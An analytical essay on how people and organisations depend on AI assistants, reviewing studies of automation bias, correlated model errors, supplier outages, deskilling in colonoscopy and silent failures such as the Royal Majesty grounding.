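THERP's levels come from expert judgement about nuclear plants, and an analyst has to choose one by considering factors such as how close two tasks are in time and place. The analyst cannot tell from the formulas which row of the table describes a particular ward or control room. Someone has to measure how people there perform when the assistant is wrong.

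### False alarms and ignored advice

The sum assumes that the person accepts every correct warning, but people often don't. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. If the laboratory researcher dismissed a quarter of the 12 useful warnings, the pair would miss 11% of hazards even if their checks were fully independent.

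Ignored advice may explain a well-known null result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or asked poor questions, but the trial measured neither. Its confidence interval, from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8, rules out a large benefit from that model in that setting.

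The sum also omits false alarms. Radpour treats them as a minor nuisance compared with a missed hazard, which is reasonable for a single alarm, but false alarms add up. Suppose ten of every 1,000 changes to a computer system are dangerous, and an assistant flags six of these along with 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 56 alarms, about 50 of them false. An engineer who has learned to dismiss false alarms may also dismiss the six real ones, so false alarms can lead to more missed hazards.

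### When the assistant finds nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice despite contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI programs that look for security flaws in code, distinguishes the two kinds of error this bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice. They make errors of omission, the kind the laboratory calculation covers, when they overlook problems that the aid did not flag.

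In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, 14 of the mammograms had false-negative AI results and another 14 had false-positive findings.

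Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI had missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. They therefore missed 29% of these cancers when working alone and 61% when the AI had found nothing. Given the 29% unaided miss rate, THERP's formula for high dependence would predict a miss rate of 64.5% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports eye-tracking results that suggest why readers missed more with the AI: they looked at these cases less often and for less time.

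This is a small study, and nearly half of its cases contained an AI error. Readers who see errors that often may learn to distrust the prompts, so dependence could be greater in a clinic where the AI is nearly always right. But readers who know that no patient is waiting for the result may check less than they would at work, so the study could also overstate dependence.

AI could still improve screening overall despite this result. Suppose the women in a screening programme have 100 cancers among them, and the AI misses 20. If readers' detection rate for those 20 falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about six more cancers. The programme still finds more cancers overall if the AI's prompts help readers find at least seven of the other 80 that they would otherwise have missed.

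The one large trial of screening, MASAI in Sweden, favoured AI. It randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, while the reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds and include those that everyone missed, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The uncertainty in this comparison ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so a small increase remains possible, but nothing suggests a large one.

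Both results can be true. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent more time on the regions that contained real lesions. The AI's prompts directed their attention, which helps when a prompt is correct and hurts when the AI misses a lesion.

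### When the advice is wrong

The best-known experiment on errors of commission, a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, predates current language models. In it, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of hospital patients with help from an AI model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) report in *From model failure to system harm* that a systematically biased model, one whose errors followed a pattern, reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations, which might have exposed the model's bad reasons, did not significantly reduce this loss.

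A smaller experiment from the same year found a far larger effect. Sánchez describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms using standard categories of suspicion after seeing a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment is good evidence that expertise does not make people immune to wrong suggestions. The effect may be a different size in a clinic, though, because the suggestions came from a simulated AI with a much higher error rate than products in clinical use.

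People also follow other people's mistakes. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. So replacing the assistant with a colleague does not restore independence if the colleague also announces an answer before the second person has looked.

Trials with language models have now tested whether training helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers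 planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the raw gap on those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show that physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, but physicians who took the course still did much worse with faulty advice than with sound advice.

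Other studies have found smaller effects or none. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% includes the many assessments in which the AI was right, so the pathologists must have followed the AI at a higher rate when it was wrong. They also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may be why they switched so rarely.

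*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in live care whose researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their own notes. They tried to classify the notes by whether the doctor had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content, but that claim is too strong. If the chatbot usually agreed with what the doctor would have written, these comparisons would not detect copying, and a few harmful cases would barely affect the average. The trial does make it unlikely that the chatbot changed doctors' decisions wholesale. Similarly, Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe Kenyan clinics where some harmful recommendations reached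 the final notes, although a later trial found no significant difference in treatment failure.

There is some evidence that people rely on less accurate assistants almost as much as on more accurate ones. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, reanalysed an experiment in which 466 online workers predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Their final answers matched the model's in 64% of cases when the model was 50% accurate, and in 66% when it was 80% accurate. Some of these matches are coincidence, because people often reach the model's answer by themselves.

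Tajima uses such data to simulate nurses' errors, with the formula

error = reliance × (1 − accuracy of the AI).

This laboratory calculation assumes a person who never errs unaided. It implies that an inexperienced nurse on a complex task needs an AI that is at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%. The figure should not be used as a purchasing standard, as Tajima recognises, because lay people guessing about dates are a poor stand-in for nurses. The formula also leaves out the errors nurses make on their own.

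### What reduces the dependence

The most direct remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier findings that deciding first reduces over-reliance. But the person then has to do the whole task, so the organisation loses much of the time it hoped to save. Withholding the advice on only some cases loses less time, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which selective withholding reduced automation bias.

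Explanations are the usual technical remedy, but their record is mixed. One plausible reason, which *Trusting the Tool* draws from earlier research, is that an explanation helps when checking it is easier than solving the problem. A radiologist can check a box drawn around a suspicious spot by looking inside it, but a fluent argument for a rare diagnosis may take as much work to check as the diagnosis itself, and the radiologist may be persuaded without checking it.

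*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, while the plain diagnosis and the ranked list did not clearly improve accuracy.

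Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a plain answer, so the reasoning did not noticeably help them reject wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced the reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain answer), and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage on the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong. At least part of the format's benefit may therefore have come from better advice.

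The ranked list did worst. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors learn to make such lists to avoid fixing on one idea too early. Perhaps a list that someone else has already ranked feels like finished work. Offering more alternatives did not lead to more thought here, although the percentages rest on few cases, since the top diagnosis was wrong in only seven of the 20.

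One remedy has worked in a randomised trial with recent language-model advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The researchers computed each rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

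The result is encouraging, but the trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The planted errors also favoured the traffic light, because researchers had inserted them by hand and there was no particular reason for three other models to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, ChatGPT would produce the errors itself, and the light would stay green whenever the other models made the same ones. The remedy's value therefore depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

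### Checks that share a model

Engineers call the failure of several defences from one shared cause a common-cause failure. Their simplest way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear plants. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that also disable every similar component. If each of *n* checks fails with probability *q*, then the probability that all of them fail is roughly

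βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The first term covers failures from the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

The three checks described earlier each miss one bad change in ten, and together they miss one in 1,000 if they are independent. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 10.7 in 1,000. This small overlap makes the combined miss rate nearly eleven times as high. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would lower the rate only to 10.1 in 1,000, and adding more could never bring it below ten, so removing the shared cause would help much more.

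Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long records of failures, but an organisation that uses AI assistants has to look for the shared causes itself. One tool may both write and test a change, or two different models may rely on the same document. A model may also read an earlier tool's output before giving its own opinion. *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether an AI auditor in this situation relies too heavily on an older program's assurance that some code is safe. The paper adapts remedies from research on people, including having the model commit to an answer first.

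Using models from different companies removes some shared causes of error, but fewer than a buyer might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

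The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value for β. But it is the relevant number for a team that runs a second model and investigates whenever the two disagree, because the team would take identical wrong answers as confirmation. If the figure carried over to the team's own work, the comparison would miss six in ten of the cases where both models were wrong.

It may not carry over to operational questions, which rarely come with a short list of options, because two models that write free text have more ways to be wrong. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A better model makes fewer errors, but a second model may then catch a smaller share of those that remain. A team can measure this by giving both models a few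 hundred past cases with known answers and counting how often the second fails when the first does.

Shared models also give otherwise unrelated organisations the same flaws. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. A hospital can normally discover that it is missing cases by comparing itself with neighbouring hospitals that catch them, but this doesn't work if they all miss the same cases.

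### When a supplier fails

An outage at a shared supplier can also make all the assistants that depend on it unavailable. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' products use to access OpenAI's models failed for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's account, its engineers had installed a new monitoring service across their clusters, large groups of servers that work together. The service made every server send resource-intensive requests to the software that manages its cluster, and in the biggest clusters these requests overwhelmed that software.

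OpenAI's engineers had tested the monitoring service on a cluster too small to reveal the problem. Cached network addresses then kept everything working for a while, so the problem became visible only after the rollout had spread. Removing the service required the management software it had disabled. Several defences thus failed from one cause, a tool meant to improve monitoring.

Unlike a shared blind spot, an outage like this is visible to all of OpenAI's customers. Staff know they have to do the work themselves, whereas a reader who trusts an AI that raises no warning doesn't know there is anything to find. But the outage affects many organisations at the same time. A company that keeps a second assistant as a backup may find that both products, though sold under different names, send their questions to the same supplier.

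An assistant for on-call engineers is most useful during a large outage, but it may run on the same cloud as the services it monitors and fail with them. During the AWS database failure in October 2025, for example, an assistant that depended on the affected region could have stopped working. A team can check for this in advance by asking each vendor which model and cloud region its product needs, and comparing the answers with the systems the product is supposed to help restore.

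## Loss of skill and system knowledge

When an assistant fails visibly, as ChatGPT did in December 2024, the work passes to the fallback, meaning the people, skills and procedures that take over. These people stayed good at the job by doing it, so they can lose skill once the assistant does part of it. An organisation may still assume that its fallback is sound because the same people did the whole job before the assistant arrived.

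### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in process plants and aircraft long before current AI. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), makes an argument with four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which tend to be the easy ones, and leave the operator with the rest.
2. Those tasks had kept the operator in practice, so the operator's skill fades once a machine does them.
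3. The operator still has to take over when the automation cannot cope.
4. By then something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less than before.

An experienced operator who moves a process to a new level by hand makes a few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the target. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. According to Bainbridge, a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like the inexperienced one. He also can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from his own last adjustment, and correcting his mistakes adds to his workload.

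Bainbridge makes a similar argument about knowledge. People recall facts best when they use them often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over from a failed automatic system doesn't have that time.

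Many AI assistants only give advice, but Bainbridge expected computer advice to cause problems too. She thought a person following it would react more slowly than someone who worked out what to do themselves, and would get no practice at doing so.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training, because people rarely need to intervene. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get practice by responding to them. By the same logic, users stay in practice with an assistant that makes an obvious mistake every week, but not with a better one that fails once a year.

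Bainbridge cites studies of how experienced and inexperienced operators differ, but she cites none for her claim that unused physical skills deteriorate, and she gives no rate. The rate matters because a skill that lasts ten years without practice would need little protection.

### What staff forget and what newcomers never learn

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through disuse. Hands-on skills may fade slowly. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. In a 2016 study, however,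 Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that automation had eroded airline pilots' manual skills.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper, estimates forgetting rates in four fields and finds that they differ by a factor of about 25. Aviation motor skills fade slowly, while exam knowledge fades fast. But the paper chose each rate to reproduce a decline that other researchers had already observed, so the model's close fit to those declines does not validate it. In one of them, students who had used GPT-4 freely for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower on exams without it, but they may never have learned the material rather than forgotten it.

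Knowledge of a particular system can go out of date even if nobody forgets anything. An engineer may still be good at debugging but not know that, since last month, one service can no longer start before another. Great Circle, an incident management consultancy, argues that engineers used to pick up this knowledge as a side effect of deploying, tuning and troubleshooting. If AI tools do that work for six months, the engineer's understanding of the system may be six months out of date when an outage begins.

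Great Circle's example is an auto-scaler, a program that adds servers when traffic grows. It normally works so well that engineers stop thinking about it, but one day it starts so many servers that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The new servers time out, restart and send their requests again. To stop this loop, engineers have to understand how the system scales, which has not been part of their daily work since the auto-scaler took over.

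This is professional judgement from a consultant who sells advice on the problem, and Great Circle offers no measurements. The example also involves ordinary automation, so it supports the general mechanism better than the claim that AI causes in months a loss of knowledge that used to take decades. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), Alex Palcuie of Anthropic's reliability team rates AI as superhuman at observing logs but says it still struggles to separate causes from correlations. If so, engineers have to make that judgement, and they need to know the system well to do it.

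Newcomers never had the skills that experienced engineers risk losing. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A company that relies on engineers who learned to work without AI assistants might likewise see no problem until those engineers leave.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to generative AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, particularly if they used the AI passively, and they were not significantly faster. Debugging is close to what an on-call engineer does in an outage, but the experiment measured learning by novices, so it can't establish what happens to an experienced team.

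### Three studies of colonoscopy

Medicine provides the best field evidence on whether experienced people lose skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

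Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

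*Brainrot* presents this as proof that AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities, but the design cannot support so strong a claim. The study randomised which days the software was on, but not which patients came before or after the software was introduced.

Those patients may well have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI. People from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find, for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

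In the study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with the software on, below the 28.4% from before it arrived, which fits this explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI had made unaided doctors worse, so trials that compare AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate its benefit. A change in patients would also produce these numbers.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the Polish result a "contested first signal" and lists further objections. The study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before, 0.063 after). The paper finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval allows a change of about 0.03 in either direction, nearly half the original figure. The study could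 therefore have missed a considerable decline in the doctors' ability to find them.

Even if the decline was real, it probably wasn't the slow loss of unused skills that Bainbridge described. The doctors used the software for only about three months, and they did 47% of the colonoscopies in that period without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to dismiss other effects of time, but it applies equally to deskilling through disuse. Their explanation is that doctors used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. That would be a change in attention, which might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

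The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they had it and after it was removed. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's share after removal differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

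Pedersen and colleagues cite timing as a reason for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. However, each Norwegian doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies after the AI was removed, so the average would barely reflect a dip in the first few days, which is the period that matters to a hospital whose software has just failed.

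The two outcome measures also differ. The Polish rate included adenomas of any size, and Sánchez reports that in one randomised trial the software's benefit was mostly in those under 10 millimetres. If doctors come to rely on the software to find the smallest polyps, the Norwegian measure would miss most of the loss. That reliance would also fit the stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it and had little to lose. The inexperienced doctors did gain, but their last phase came an average of about two years after they joined the trial, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

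The trial is less reassuring than its size suggests, because only 2,120 of the 5,013 colonoscopies compare experienced doctors before and after. Pedersen and colleagues also designed the trial to detect a rise of five percentage points with the software on. The odds ratio for experienced doctors after the software was removed was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which overlaps the Polish interval. A true odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 24%, is compatible with both studies. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that, if the true effects were identical, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

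A third study makes timing a less convincing explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that used the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. As in Poland, some examinations were done with AI and others without it, but the unaided detection rate did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved.

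| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use during the unaided work | On other days | None, after removal | In other rooms |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, no novices |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after | 2,356 over three years |
| Finding that counted | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
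| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | No decline |

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because the study covered only one centre and its team included developers of the software, as the editorial acknowledges. Doctors can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

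None of the three studies measured deskilling as strictly as *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines it. The paper counts people as deskilled if they decide worse without the algorithm than they would have if they had never used it. Measuring this requires a comparison group that works over the same period and never uses the algorithm. On current evidence, a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks unlikely for polyps of 5 millimetres or more, but a smaller or shorter loss remains quite possible.

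### Why lost skill stays hidden

*AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it considers, because people who used to pass an assessment start to do badly on it. The decline is visible only if somebody assesses them without the assistant. Most workplaces record the combined results of people and assistant, which can stay excellent while the people's own skills get worse.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had used AI solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have been weaker solvers to begin with. But they were also faster with AI than they later were without it, by an average of 0.22 puzzles a minute. A manager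 who saw only their assisted results would have overestimated how fast they could work alone, whether or not using AI had harmed their skill.

Engineers have the same difficulty with standby equipment. A backup generator may break in May without anyone noticing until a power cut in December. This is a dormant failure, and a simple formula estimates how much of the time such equipment is unavailable. Let λ be the failure rate and T the time between tests. The chance of a failure during one interval is about λT. A failure comes halfway through the interval on average, so the generator then stays broken for about T/2, or half the interval. Average unavailability is therefore about

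λT/2.

If the generator fails once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 a year), testing it every two years leaves it unavailable about 10% of the time. Testing it every three months reduces this to about 1.25%, although it fails just as often. The formula holds when λT is small, every test finds the fault, and repairs are quick.

Frequent testing matters for people too, but the generator's figures do not apply to them because skill fades gradually. Suppose a nurse stays above the required standard for six months after practising a manual procedure, then falls below it. Practising every three months keeps her ready all the time, but practising every two years leaves her unready for 18 months out of 24, or 75% of the time, compared with the 10% the formula gave for the generator.

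People also differ from generators in ways that affect the choice of remedy. A drill gives staff practice as well as measuring their skill, whereas testing a generator doesn't improve it. Generators in different buildings mostly break at different times, but an assistant takes practice away from the whole team at once, so an engineer who is out of practice may have no one better prepared to call. A newcomer who never learned the skill would also fail a drill, but would then need teaching rather than a refresher.

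### Fallback drills

In a fallback drill, staff do the work without the assistant, either on the live system or in a simulation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, training them on simulators. She wrote that a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on their intelligence.

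Current proposals are similar. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Great Circle recommends manual deployments at low-risk times and exercises in which engineers investigate a production problem while their AI tools are down.

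A drill should match the loss it is meant to prevent. Regular repetition can maintain a manual skill, but engineers have to practise on the current system to keep their knowledge of it up to date. Announcing the drill and briefing staff beforehand gives them time to prepare that they wouldn't have in a real failure. The organisation should also measure how long the team takes to reach safe manual control, and compare this with a measurement from before the assistant was introduced. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether the team has become slower or was always slow. It also needs enough people to do the work by hand, and may no longer have them after staff cuts.

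When an assistant improves results, practising without it on real patients means worse care for some of them. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with the software and 31.9% before it. If they worked without it in one colonoscopy out of ten, they would miss polyps in about eight more patients per 1,000 than if they always used it, which is a small harm if the practice preserves their skill.

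It is uncertain whether drills prevent this loss of skill. Neither van de Sande and colleagues nor Great Circle cites a trial comparing teams that drill with teams that don't. Airlines require recurrent training, which shows that the industry considers practice necessary but not how much is enough. There is better evidence for changing the assistant itself. *The enrichment paradox* cites a finding that students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of direct answers showed no decline on the unaided exam. Because an outage may leave no time for hints, this approach suits training better than incident response.

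The Polish study raises a problem for the advice to practice with the AI off. Its doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, far more practice than any drill would provide. If their decline was real, this practice did not prevent it. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. A hospital group could run one by randomly assigning some doctors to regular sessions without AI and testing everyone unaided at the start and a year later.

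## Errors that raise no alarm

A fallback team can take over only if somebody realises the assistant has failed. But some failures look like normal operation because the output, though wrong or incomplete, arrives on time and in its usual form. An assistant may give a plausible but false answer, an important alert may never appear, or accuracy may decline after deployment. Official investigations of two accidents from before modern AI show how such errors can go unnoticed.

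### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

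The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came apart and the receiver lost its satellite signal. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. The resulting positions took no account of wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily to the west for the next 33 hours. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours seems to count from departure.)

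The receiver detected the loss of signal and indicated it in four ways, none of which alerted the officers:

- It chirped for one second, but it was in the chart room behind the bridge console, where the officers probably couldn't hear it.
- It displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, which the officers overlooked when they copied down positions.
- It closed a switch that could have set off a louder alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
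- It marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot, which came from another manufacturer, did not check that mark.

The autopilot's designers had expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or a frozen position. This receiver kept sending new coordinates in the normal format. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal dead reckoning, so each manufacturer relied on its own assumption about the other's equipment.

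The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. After the cable failed, both positions came from dead reckoning with the same speed and compass data, so they would have agreed however far the ship drifted.

The crew's own checks also depended on the GPS receiver. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, using coordinates from the GPS. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. The captain therefore had two buoy reports, a plotted chart and a radar map that all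 agreed, but all depended on a receiver whose antenna was disconnected.

The officers expected GPS faults to be obvious because earlier brief losses of signal had made the radar map jump about and had usually set off the autopilot's alarm. The NTSB suggests that they had come to rely on that alarm instead of reading the receiver's display.

A second navigation system, Loran-C, used radio signals from land and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because at the average rate of drift the gap would already have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

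Near Bermuda the two systems normally differed by up to a mile, so an alarm that compared them automatically would have needed a wide limit, perhaps two miles, to avoid constant false warnings. The ship drifted at about half a knot on average, so even with that limit the alarm would have sounded within about six hours, more than a day before the grounding.

### False diagnoses in incident response

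A language model can also produce a wrong answer in the normal format. Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, used Claude to investigate Claude's outages and described a diagnosis that it kept getting wrong.

When Claude answers a user, its servers store intermediate calculations in a cache so they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new word. If the servers lose the cache, they must reprocess many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. The lost cache had caused the extra load, so the team needed to repair the cache, but each time Claude concluded that demand had risen and that the team should add servers.

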